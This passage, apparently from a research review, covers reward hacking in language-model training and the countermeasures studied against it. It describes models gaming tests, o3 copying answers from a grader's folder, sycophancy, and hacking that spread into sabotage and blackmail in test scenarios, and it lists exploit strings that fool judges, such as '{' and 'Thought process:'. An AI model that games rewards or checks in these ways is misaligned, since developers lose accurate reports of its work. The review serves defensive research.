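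Discarding too many rollouts is also risky. In one run, the probe screened out more than half of them, and the hacks it missed came to dominate the remainder. A penalty would work better when the monitor misses exploits, while screening does less damage when the main problem is false alarms. Overall accuracy doesn't settle the choice, since a monitor can be wrong half the time and still catch nearly every hack.

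### Retraining the reward model on exploits

The LeetCode experiment changed the reward during training but did not change the grader. A developer can also collect exploits, retrain the reward model on them, and then train a policy against the retrained model. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach as a baseline for a more elaborate method.

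They first trained a "hacker" model to get high scores from a fixed reward model. At the same time, they trained an "auditor", a small classifier that reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability A that a response is genuine. The hacker earned more for responses that the auditor failed to detect, so each model made the other's task harder. In the second stage, they trained an ordinary policy and multiplied its reward R by a power of the auditor's estimate:

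R_gated = R × A^γ

For coding tasks, γ was 3. In a test where genuine responses and exploits both had high rewards, the estimate A averaged 0.89 for genuine responses and 0.21 for exploits. At those values, the gate reduces a reward of 0.9 to 0.63 for a genuine response and to less than 0.01 for an exploit. The gate can reduce a positive reward almost to 0 but never below, so it withholds reward instead of adding a penalty.

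The coding tasks let a model either write a general solution or game the visible tests, for example by hard-coding outputs. GPT-4 judged which responses were gaming, and held-out tests measured real success. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were:

| Training | Gaming the tests | Passing held-out tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Original reward model | 56.9% | 37.1% |
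| Original reward model, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Reward model retrained on the hacker's outputs | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Original reward model with the auditor | 18.4% | 38.4% |

Retraining the reward model on exploits reduced gaming by 43 percent with almost no loss of real success. Two other models gave similar results. This is direct evidence that what a reward model learns from exploits can still reduce gaming under reinforcement learning. But the policy still gamed the tests more than eight times as often as it did before reinforcement learning.

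How much retraining helped depends on the baseline. The runs with the auditor also penalized drift from the starting model. If the run with the retrained reward model did too, the fairer baseline is 43.7 percent, and retraining reduced gaming by only about a quarter. All of these tasks involved single responses, so the result may not hold for agents that take many steps.

Beigi and colleagues attribute the auditor's advantage to the fact that it checks every response during training, whereas they describe retraining as a one-time repair that a policy can eventually get around. That explanation is incomplete, because a reward model also scores every response, and the auditor did not learn anything new during the second stage either. The auditor may have done better because it only had to detect exploitation, while a retrained reward model has to represent both quality and exploitation in a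 single score.

### Choosing which exploits to learn from

A hacker's outputs include some good responses, so Beigi and colleagues needed a way to select the exploits. For each prompt, they already had a preferred response and a rejected one from ordinary preference data. They scored each of the hacker's responses by

S = (1 − C) × G

G is the amount by which the hacker's reward exceeds the preferred response's, divided by the gap between the rewards of the preferred and rejected responses. If the rejected response scores 1, the preferred one 2 and the hacker's 3, then G is 1. C compares directions in the reward model's internal representation. It is 1 if the hacker's response differs from the rejected one in the same direction as the preferred response does, and 0 if the two directions are unrelated. A high S therefore means that the hacker's response scores better than the preferred one,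 but for different reasons.

The choice of negatives had a large effect on the policy trained with the auditor:

| Negatives for the auditor | Gaming the tests |
|---|---|
| Random | 39.6% |
| All of the hacker's outputs | 27.9% |
| Outputs with high G | 21.7% |
| Exploits confirmed by the task's own measures | 19.8% |
| Outputs with high S | 18.4% |

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to holding the method fixed while varying how hard the negatives are. Replacing random negatives with selected exploits more than halved the rate of gaming. Most of that improvement came from using the hacker's outputs as negatives and then keeping only those with unusually high rewards. Both steps select outputs that the current reward model overrates.

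Selecting negatives by direction could have given them a telltale feature, such as a style of comment. Beigi and colleagues tested for this using genuine responses with a low C and exploits with a high C. They measured AUC, the probability that the auditor rates a random genuine response above a random exploit (0.5 is chance). The auditor's AUC fell only from 0.82 to 0.79, so it had not relied on direction alone. For an auditor trained on negatives selected only by C, AUC fell from 0.70 to 0.57.

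The auditor's accuracy is less clear. For coding, the paper reports an AUC of 0.84 but also error rates of 5.6 percent on genuine responses and 5.2 percent on exploits. Those error rates imply an AUC of at least 0.89, so the figures must come from different test sets.

An auditor trained on one kind of hacking also reduced other kinds, though not equally. Beigi and colleagues studied test gaming, excessive length and sycophancy (agreeing with a user at the expense of accuracy). An auditor trained on length reduced sycophancy from 72.4 to 42.1 percent. One trained on sycophancy reduced test gaming from 61.3 percent to only 48.2 percent, while one trained on coding reduced it to 19.6 percent.

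Even that small reduction may not reflect real detection, because the sycophancy auditor's AUC on coding exploits was 0.58, not much better than guessing. The noisier reward may have slowed the policy's learning instead. An ordinary penalty for drift also reduced gaming, to 47.9 percent for Llama-2-7B, which appears to be the model in the transfer test. For now, developers who want to stop test gaming need examples of it.

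### Negatives that contain the forbidden action

The content of the negatives matters in DPO as well. In *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, Yu (2026) trained agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel and office tasks. Some of the data the agents read contains a prompt injection, an instruction planted by an attacker. A program based on a written security policy checks every tool call. For example, it forbids sending money to anyone the user did not name and who is not in the account's history.

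A forbidden payment is a well-formed tool call, and the user's task can succeed despite it. Of 570 successful training trajectories, 71 contained a call that the program would deny. A check of task success misses these violations, as it misses exploits. But the agent gains no reward from them, so the experiment measures whether the agent obeys rules under attack, not whether it hacks its reward.

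Yu first trained Qwen3-8B to imitate its own successful trajectories that contained no violations. Every DPO run then started from that model and drew on the same preferred trajectories. The runs differed only in how the experiment chose and cut the rejected ones:

| Rejected trajectories | Pairs | Rejected trajectories with a violation | Violation rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | | | 28.8% |
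| Failures without a violation | 73 | 0% | 31.9% |
| Successful attacks | 113 | 54% | 22.0% |
| Any failures | 93 | 55% | 20.2% |
| Violations | 113 | 100% | 10.3% |

Before any training, 37.2 percent of test trajectories contained at least one forbidden call (the violation rate). Using failures without a violation as negatives did not reduce this rate further. These negatives act much like screening, since the forbidden actions appear in neither half of the pair. The more often the negatives contained a violation, the fewer violations the trained agent committed.

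This supports the distinction between near-misses and exploits. Learning to avoid its own ordinary failures did not make the agent follow the rules. The number of pairs does not explain the difference. A run with only 73 of the violation pairs had a violation rate of 6.2 percent, compared with 9.2 percent for the matching run with all 113.

Part of the benefit came from where the negative examples ended. Yu cut each violating trajectory immediately after the forbidden call, to attribute the failure to that call. When he cut the same trajectories at a random turn, as in most of the other runs, the violation rate was 16.9 percent instead of 9.2 percent. This comparison uses only one run of each kind, and the statistical interval for the difference just reaches zero. One program both labeled the training data and measured the violation rate, so any mistakes in its rules would affect both.

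### When an agent stops trying

An agent can avoid a forbidden action by avoiding the tool altogether. After training on violations, Yu's agent made 2.2 permitted payments per 100 trajectories, down from 24.4. It also stopped creating calendar events in the travel tasks. Both travel test tasks that required changing the user's data needed a calendar event, and the success rate on those tasks fell from 64.3 percent to 0.

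This problem did not show in the overall success rate because the agent improved at office tasks. Across all tasks that required such a change, the success rate was 21.5 percent before training and 21.1 percent afterwards.

Yu tested the agent in 41 situations that each allowed a comparison between a forbidden call and a similar permitted one. Training reduced the forbidden calls from 56.1 percent to 0, while the permitted ones rose slightly from 19.5 to 24.4 percent, so the agent had not merely learned to do less. It could distinguish good payments and emails from bad ones in these situations, but it refused every hotel reservation and calendar event.

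One reason is that the training data contained too few permitted uses of some tools. The safe trajectories included no payments, and emails in the travel tasks were permitted 3 times and denied 120 times. An agent that sees a tool almost only in rejected trajectories has few examples from which to learn when it may use the tool. The checking program made this worse by denying some actions that users had requested. In 26 of the 71 successful trajectories with a violation, the action flagged as a violation was the one the user had requested.

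Yu limited the negative examples for each tool to twice the number of its permitted uses. This raised overall success to 43.9 percent, from 39.9 percent with the usual training, and kept violations at 11.0 percent. But the agent still completed none of the travel tasks that required a change.

The most extreme case came from simulated airline customer service. After DPO, the agent made no changes to any booking in 60 conversations, so it committed no violations. It still passed 31.7 percent of the tasks, down from 40.0 percent before DPO. A developer who looked only at the violation rate would have considered the training a complete success. Any test of training against exploits therefore needs tasks where the right answer uses the same tools as the exploit.

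### Less hacking or less spread?

Reward hacking can have effects beyond the tasks where a model learns it. When Beigi and colleagues trained a model only to game code tests, its sycophancy rate rose from 36.2 to 58.7 percent. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported more serious effects in 2025. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned to hack coding environments went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals.

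Some methods try to prevent this spread without preventing the hacking itself. The best known is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that the hack is acceptable and remove the instruction afterwards. The model is meant to associate cheating with the instruction, not with a general willingness to misbehave. Jose and Stastny write that this method prevented the spread most reliably of the mitigations that MacDiarmid and colleagues tested.

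Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect with Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so the model could pass only by exploiting the environment, and gave it hints on how to do so. They then measured misconduct in unrelated situations. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that monitors it. In another, it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules.

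Without inoculation, models that learned to hack behaved worse in these situations. Inoculated models also learned to hack, but their misconduct scores were close to those of models that never learned to hack. But inoculation prompting had no measurable benefit in an earlier replication by Golechha and colleagues, so the effect may depend on the model or the environment.

Putting the same message into the model's earlier training did not work. Jose and Stastny trained the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find faults in an environment. The model then spoke more favourably of hacking, but it learned to hack faster and afterwards scored 0.37 to 0.55 for misconduct, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents. Descriptions of exploits can therefore do harm even when they come with a reassuring explanation.

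Whether inoculation reduces hacking itself depends on the experiment. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a model that imitated examples of test hacking under prompts that asked for hacks, but did not learn to hack from them. In the LeetCode experiment, where the model discovered the hack through reinforcement learning, the same approach was unreliable. Some runs had low hacking rates once the researchers removed the prompt, but in others the model hacked almost every time. The prompt that gave the best protection also reduced programming performance the most.

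Penalties and inoculation prompts therefore need separate measurements. A penalty is meant to stop the exploit, which may also prevent broader misconduct. Anthropic researchers found that penalizing hacks with an exact detector limited such misconduct in a large model. An inoculated model may behave well elsewhere while still cheating on its tests, so a low misconduct score is not evidence of less reward hacking.

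### Closing the loophole instead

The simplest alternative to punishing an exploit is to make it impossible. In the LeetCode experiment, the researchers also trained Qwen3-4B in an environment where replacing `run_tests()` had no effect. When they later tested this model with the loophole open, it hacked about 0 percent of the time, as did the model trained with a penalty and an exact monitor. Jose and Stastny also trained non-hacking models in a version of their environment with the loopholes patched, and these models showed little misconduct.

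Detecting an exploit exactly often requires the same information as closing the loophole. The exact monitor in the LeetCode experiment depended on the full set of tests, and a developer who has reliable tests could use their results as the reward instead of detecting exploits. Training against exploits is more useful when the developer cannot repair the grader, for example because it is a model that judges open-ended writing.

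Closing loopholes also reduces reward hacking in models that are already trained. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models tasks such as analysing logs and building data pipelines, in an environment with the weaknesses common in public benchmarks. In one task, the agent had to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log. OpenAI's o3 found a folder that the grader used and copied the answers from it. When Thaman made the folder inaccessible, the same model solved the task without cheating.

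Thaman's other changes included protecting the files used for grading, rejecting incomplete outputs and checking each step of a task. Together, they reduced the share of runs with an exploit from 6.5 to 0.8 percent. The success rate barely changed, going from 83.2 to 82.8 percent. The 13 models' individual exploit rates average 4.6 percent, so the 6.5 percent figure apparently covers a different mix of runs. Protecting the grading process was the most effective single change and reduced exploits by 41.5 percent, followed by restricting access to files, which reduced them by 36.9 percent.

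These changes remove opportunities to cheat but do not alter the models, which may still use any that remain. Thaman tested this by making the honest solution harder while leaving the same exploits available. The exploit rate rose for every model. It went from 11.8 to 19.6 percent for o3 and from 0 to 1.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, though the second change is too small to be reliable on its own. A model that never cheats on easy tasks may therefore start cheating on harder ones.

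The models in Thaman's study date from 2025 or earlier, but hacking rates still vary widely among newer ones. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports tests by the security company Gray Swan in which rates ranged from 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Readers cannot tell from these rates how the developers trained the models, or therefore which method worked.

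Developers are likely to combine these approaches. After several of its models were involved in cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that reward misaligned behaviour, and expanded its alignment training. It also said that reducing reward hacking in reinforcement learning gets harder as models advance.

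## Do new exploits replace the ones trained away?

New exploits often appear, at least when a developer repairs a reward model once and then trains against it again. In the most direct test, Baldo and colleagues retrained their reward model on the exploits of a policy that wrote counselling replies. When they trained a policy against the new model, the replies again improved for a while and then got worse, while the reward kept rising. Some of the exploits were new, but others were among the original ones.

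### Retraining once on known exploits

The original reward model was trained on about 30,000 preference samples based on annotations by clinical psychologists. While a policy was being trained against it, a language model listed 20 behaviours that the reward model seemed to overrate. They included asking several questions at once and padding a simple suggestion with an explanation of how it affects the nervous system.

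Baldo and colleagues then added their roughly 15,000 new pairs, which contrast replies with and without these behaviours, to the original data and retrained the model. Its accuracy on the test set rose from 78.48 to 78.61 percent, so a developer who looked only at this figure would have seen almost no change.

The researchers measured the quality of the replies independently with MindEval, a benchmark of simulated conversations in which a language model rates the counsellor from 1 to 6. The MindEval score rose and then fell during training with the new reward model, as it had with the old one.

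In a separate run with the new reward model, the language model listed 15 overrated behaviours, which Baldo and colleagues describe as mostly different from the first 20. But "Stacked multi-part questions" is on both lists, and at least four other entries on the new list describe old behaviours, such as restating what the person said before asking a question.

A few behaviours seem new. The policy sometimes ended conversations with a single word, such as "Night", or asked how an exercise had felt before the person had tried it. Most of the behaviours on the first list make replies longer, so the new pairs may have taught the reward model to overrate short replies.

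The lists would probably have differed somewhat without any retraining. The language model read only 32 rollouts at a time and could add at most one behaviour each time, so two runs with the same reward model could produce different lists. When Baldo and colleagues used the original reward model to train a policy on whole conversations, they got a list of 13 behaviours that only partly matched the first 20. They did not repeat the original single-reply run to see how much its list would change.

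The choice of pairs may also have limited the repair. Every preferred reply had scored in the top quarter under the original reward model, so it could contain other habits that the model overrated but nobody had listed. The rejected replies did not have to score highly, so the original model may already have ranked many of the pairs correctly, in which case the Bradley–Terry loss would have given those pairs little weight. The paper does not report how the retrained model scored the listed behaviours, so it is unclear how many of the original faults the retraining corrected.

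This result comes from one retraining on one task, with a private set of conversations and a proprietary reward model. It shows that a single repair can fail, but not how often repairs fail.

### Penalties added during training

Baldo and colleagues' own method, Dynalize, leaves the reward model unchanged and subtracts penalties from its score while the policy trains:

reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalized behaviours

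For example, a reply that scores 1.2 but shows two penalized behaviours gets a reward of 0.2, so a plain reply that scores 0.6 now earns more reward.

The list of penalties changes during training:

1. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent rollouts and their scores. It looks for faults in those that scored above their group's average, because training already discourages the others.
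2. It proposes a penalty if it finds the same fault in at least two groups. A second check discards the proposal if an existing penalty already covers the fault.
3. A smaller model checks every new rollout for all the behaviours on the list.
4. If none of the rollouts in a step shows a behaviour, Dynalize drops that penalty. It can add the penalty again later.

Baldo and colleagues tested this on counselling and on short stories, which they scored from 0 to 100 with EQ-Bench, a creative-writing benchmark. The final scores below are averages from the last quarter of training:

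| Benchmark | Training reward | Best score | Final score | Final score from the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindEval | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 1.00 |
| MindEval | With penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 0.92 |
| EQ-Bench | Reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 12.19 |
| EQ-Bench | With penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 | 10.93 |

Policies trained with penalties scored lower on the reward model and higher on both benchmarks than those trained without them. A developer could have avoided part of the final gap by stopping the training without penalties at its best point, but would have needed an independent measure of quality to know when to stop. Penalties still raised the best score by 0.23 points on MindEval and 3.2 on EQ-Bench.

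The model GLM 5.2 proposed the penalties and also judged both benchmarks, so it might have favoured replies that avoided the faults it had listed. This bias is unlikely to explain the MindEval result, because two other judges found final gaps of 0.46 and 0.64 points, compared with GLM's 0.45. The paper reports no similar check for the stories.

The penalties reduced exploits but did not eliminate them. On new prompts, the average counselling reply showed fewer than two of the 20 listed behaviours, compared with more than four when training used only the reward model. GLM was still proposing penalties near the end of training, at steps 177, 182 and 187 of 200. Several later penalties were variations on earlier ones. For example, the penalties from steps 25, 102 and 177 all cover explanations of psychology or neuroscience that the person had not asked for. Penalizing flagged behaviour can leave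 behaviour that is harder to flag. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) similarly found that later outputs often kept the same exploit while appearing more compliant.

Dynalize can only penalize behaviour that has already appeared in the rollouts, and it needs a judge to read every rollout. It can also be combined with retraining the reward model. A policy trained with both did better on MindEval than one trained with the retrained reward model alone.

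### Predicting the first exploit

Dynalize responds only after an exploit appears. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict which loophole a policy would exploit first. They studied judges that compare a model's answer to a mathematics problem with a reference answer. Some judges accept responses that contain no answer, such as a single "{" or the words "Thought process:".

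They expressed each pattern's exposure as the average number of rewards it would earn per training step. If the policy writes N responses per step, a share p of them show the pattern and the judge wrongly accepts a share a of those, the exposure is

E = N × p × a

With 256 responses per step, two patterns might compare as follows:

| Response | Share of responses | Accepted by the judge | Expected rewards per step |
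|---|---|---|---|
| A bare claim that the answer is correct | 2% | 60% | 3.1 |
| Only "Thought process:" | 1% | 90% | 2.3 |

The judge is easier to fool with "Thought process:", but the bare claim earns more rewards because the policy produces it twice as often. The policy should therefore exploit the bare claim first.

Exposure also gives a rough estimate of when this will happen. If an exploit takes hold after earning a certain number of rewards, doubling its exposure should halve the time it takes. Lyu and colleagues found nearly this relationship in their main runs:

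ln(step) = 5.64 − 1.03 × ln(E)

For the example, the formula predicts that the bare claim would take hold at about step 89, and "Thought process:" at about step 119 if no other exploit took hold first. The 90 percent range for these estimates runs from roughly half the predicted step to nearly twice it.

### Testing the prediction

The policy in these experiments was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model. In 174,760 responses, Lyu and colleagues found only 19 examples of any of the 14 patterns they wanted to study. At that rate, even a judge that accepted every example would have given fewer than 0.03 rewards per step.

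The researchers therefore planted the 14 patterns by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing about a quarter of them with examples of the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4 percent of the examples. They rotated these shares across three versions of the policy, so a pattern that was common in one version was rarer in another, while the judges stayed the same.

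They recorded each pattern's exposure before training, then trained these policies with GRPO for 300 steps against seven judges. They considered a pattern exploited when its share of wrong but accepted answers had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive tests.

This happened in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the pattern with the highest exposure took hold first. The pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of these runs, and the pattern that the policy produced most often came first in only two.

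The 12 runs are less independent than the number suggests, because they started from only three fine-tuned policies. Lyu and colleagues also ran six smaller tests, each with its own starting policy and only two planted patterns, which together made up 3 to 3.8 percent of the examples. They chose pairs in which one pattern was more common and the judge accepted the other more often. Exposure predicted the first exploit in all six tests. Three of them were:

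| Test | Pattern | Share of responses | Accepted by the judge | Expected rewards per step | Took hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claim of a correct answer from an "advanced algorithm" | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | Step 60 |
| 1 | Claim that unnamed theorems prove the answer | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | No |
| 2 | "{" | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | Step 40 |
| 2 | "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | Step 50 |
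| 3 | Claim that unnamed theorems prove the answer | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | Step 60 |
| 3 | Fake system notice | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | No |

A developer who looked only at the judge's errors would have predicted the first two tests incorrectly, and one who looked only at the policy's habits would have been wrong about the third.

A more accurate judge can be easier to exploit. Fine-tuning one judge in the study raised its balanced accuracy on the policy's ordinary answers from 93.3 to 97.9 percent, but it also raised the share of problems on which the judge accepted "{" from 13 to 63 percent. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one.

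### What happens after a patch?

Lyu and colleagues then simulated a patch by repeating four of the runs that had led to exploitation, with a rule that stopped one pattern from ever earning a reward. An exploit still became established in all four runs.

In two of these runs, the researchers blocked the pattern that had originally won. A different pattern replaced it both times, taking hold only 10 and 20 steps later than the original had. In the other two runs, they blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, and the original winner won again. Fixing the judge's most obvious fault therefore did not prevent the exploit that the policy was already likely to find.

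Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in three of the four runs. In the fourth, it predicted the fake system notice, but a different pattern became the first exploit. The judge accepted the notice 30 percent of the time and the policy's other responses 26 percent of the time, so the notice had little advantage over an ordinary attempt.

This example shows a limit of exposure, which counts rewards but not how much each one changes the policy. If the judge accepts a share q of all the responses in a group, then a pattern's average advantage, before any division by the standard deviation, is

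average advantage = a − q

This also explains why one exploit sometimes replaces another without a patch. Suppose the judge accepts a fraction q of all responses, and q is 20 percent at the start of training. In the earlier example, the bare claim has an average advantage of +0.4 and "Thought process:" has +0.7. The claim gets slightly more reinforcement overall because it is twice as common (2% × 0.4 = 0.8%, compared with 1% × 0.7 = 0.7%). But once the claim makes up nearly every response, q approaches 60 percent and the claim's advantage falls to about 0. "Thought process:" still has an advantage of +0.3, so it can now spread.

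A second exploit later took hold in six of the main, patched and two-pattern runs, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. In test 2 in the table, "Thought process:" took hold 10 steps after "{" and had replaced it by the end of training. This reversal did not happen in test 1 because the policy had stopped producing the claim about theorems and so could not be rewarded for it.

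### Why exploits spread only on hard problems

Lyu and colleagues trained separate policies on hard and easy problems. The original model had solved the hard ones once or twice in eight attempts, and the easy ones five to seven times. Exploits took hold in 12 of the 21 runs on hard problems with planted patterns, but in none of the 12 runs on easy problems.

Early in training, the judges accepted 14.7 percent of the planted patterns in both problem sets, so they were no easier to fool on the hard problems. Each accepted exploit counted for more on the hard problems because honest answers earned fewer rewards there.

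In the version of GRPO used here, the trainer divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of eight where the judge accepts a share q, the mean reward is q and the standard deviation is √(8q(1 − q)/7). An accepted response therefore gets an advantage of

(1 − q) / √(8q(1 − q)/7) = √(7(1 − q)/(8q))

An exploit's advantage is 2.47 if it is the only one of eight responses that the judge accepts, but 0.54 if the judge also accepts five honest answers. In the experiment, accepted exploits counted for about 2.6 times as much on hard problems as on easy ones. If the advantage were not divided by the standard deviation, they would still count for about twice as much on hard problems.

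The hard and easy problems also came from different sources, which could explain part of the result. But the result is consistent with Thaman's finding that models cheated more when the honest solution was harder. It also suggests that a developer should look for exploits on tasks the policy cannot yet solve, even if the same judge seems safe on easier ones.

### Using exposure to choose negatives

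A negative example is useful against reward hacking if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. Training the judge to reject an exploit will make little difference if the policy never produces it or the judge already rejects it.

In the earlier example, suppose a developer retrains the judge on bare claims until it accepts only 5 percent of them. The exposure of bare claims falls from 3.1 rewards per step to about 0.3. But the exposure of "Thought process:" is still 2.3, so it becomes the most likely exploit, and the predicted takeover moves from step 89 to step 119. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold. To prevent exploitation altogether, the developer would have to reduce every pattern's exposure to a low level, and that level would probably have to be lower for a longer training run.

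Exposure also changes during training. As the policy learns, it produces some patterns more often and abandons others, and retraining the judge changes what it accepts. A set of negatives that covers the main exploits at the start can therefore miss the ones that matter later. Developers have to keep selecting hard negatives, using new rollouts from the current policy and new tests of the current judge.

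This need not take much compute. Lyu and colleagues used 4,000 responses, about 5 percent of the number in one training run, to estimate how often a policy produced each pattern. They also tested a representative example of each pattern on 471 problems to see how often the judge accepted it. Knowing which patterns to count is harder, because exposure isn't measured for an exploit that nobody has listed.

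The experiment provides little evidence about how often exploits arise naturally, since the researchers had to plant them. It used one small policy and crude patterns. None included a boxed final answer, the usual format for these problems, so a simple form check could have rejected them all. A policy might then have learned to put the same text inside a box, but the researchers did not test that. The well-formed exploits that coding agents discover are harder to list and count.

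### Searching for faults in a reward model

A developer can also look for mistakes in a reward model before a policy exploits them. *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) does this with REFORM, a method that uses the reward model's own scores to guide the search.

To find bad responses that score too highly, REFORM starts with a language model trained on preference data with the labels reversed, so that it tends to write the kind of response that people rejected. At each word or word fragment, REFORM takes the model's five most likely continuations and favours the one that most increases the reward model's score, in a way meant to keep the text fluent. To find good responses with low scores, it starts with a model trained on the correct labels and favours continuations that reduce the score.

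Pathmanathan and Huang applied this to the 5 percent of training pairs that the reward model ranked most confidently. If a new version of the rejected response scored higher than the preferred one, or a new version of the preferred response scored lower than the rejected one, they added the corrected pair to the training data. They then trained a new reward model from scratch.

They tested this with a 7-billion-parameter model on two preference datasets covering helpful and harmless responses. They altered test responses by making them wordier, or by repeating, misspelling or capitalizing harmful words. On average, these changes caused fewer mistakes in the retrained models than in the originals, though the retrained models did slightly worse with capitalization. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell slightly, from 63.3 to 62.7 percent on one dataset and from 68.8 to 67.0 percent on the other.

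On the second collection, when the researchers continued training the existing reward model on only the new pairs instead of starting again from scratch, its accuracy fell to 51.5 percent, close to chance.

Pathmanathan and Huang also used the improved reward model to train policies and to choose among 16 responses. In both cases, the resulting responses were slightly less harmful, according to a language model judge, and about as readable. This is better evidence than accuracy on test pairs, but they stopped the main reinforcement learning run early and didn't look for new exploits. They also say they aren't claiming that their reward model is robust to every kind of change.

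REFORM finds responses that the reward model scores incorrectly, but it doesn't measure how often the policy in training would produce them, so some may rarely occur. The responses may also share the style of the model that wrote them, and the new reward model could rely on that style as a cue.

### Repairing a reward repeatedly

The best evidence for repeated repair comes from outside language models. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) tests a method called Preference-Based Reward Repair in four simulated environments with known reward hacks. In one, an agent controls self-driving cars joining a motorway. The intended goal is to shorten everyone's journey, but the original reward is the average speed of all vehicles, so the agent learns to block the entrance and keep traffic on the motorway moving quickly.

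The method keeps the original reward and learns a correction g for each step of a trajectory:

repaired reward = original reward + g

It then repeats the following cycle:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Compare its trajectories with those of a reference policy, which may be a fairly poor one.
3. Collect preferences between them and update the correction.

In the traffic example, the preferences would rank a trajectory in which cars join the motorway above one in which they block the entrance. A reward model could learn this by raising the reward for joining or lowering it for blocking. The method pushes the model towards lowering the reward for blocking, and towards leaving the reward unchanged where it already matches the preferences. Both effects are weaker in later rounds, in case the original reward has other faults.

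Unlike Baldo and colleagues' single retraining, this process collects negatives from each new policy. If the latest policy has found a different exploit, that exploit appears in the next set of comparisons. Beigi and colleagues also let one model search for exploits while another learned to detect them, but they stopped updating the detector before training the main policy.

Within the number of preferences the researchers allowed, Preference-Based Reward Repair did as well as or better than every alternative they tested in all four environments. Its policies also outperformed the reference policies in every environment. Replacing its loss with the standard preference loss made the results worse and less stable, so the improvement did not come only from collecting new comparisons.

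These results depended on preferences simulated from the true reward with some random noise, whereas a person may miss an exploit or prefer the wrong trajectory. The environments were also much simpler than those language-model agents work in, and each result averaged only three runs.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that, with perfectly consistent preferences, unlimited data and unlimited repairs, the final policy will be at least as good as the reference policy, though not necessarily the best possible. They also prove a limit on the total loss from mistakes during learning, but only for a version with an extra search procedure that they did not use in their experiments.

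They also tested whether the repairs would survive more training. With the traffic reward and a pandemic-management reward, policies did as well or better when trained for longer than during the repairs. In a simulation of insulin treatment, however, performance eventually got worse. A repaired reward may therefore need checking again whenever a policy trains on it for longer than the policies that exposed its earlier faults.
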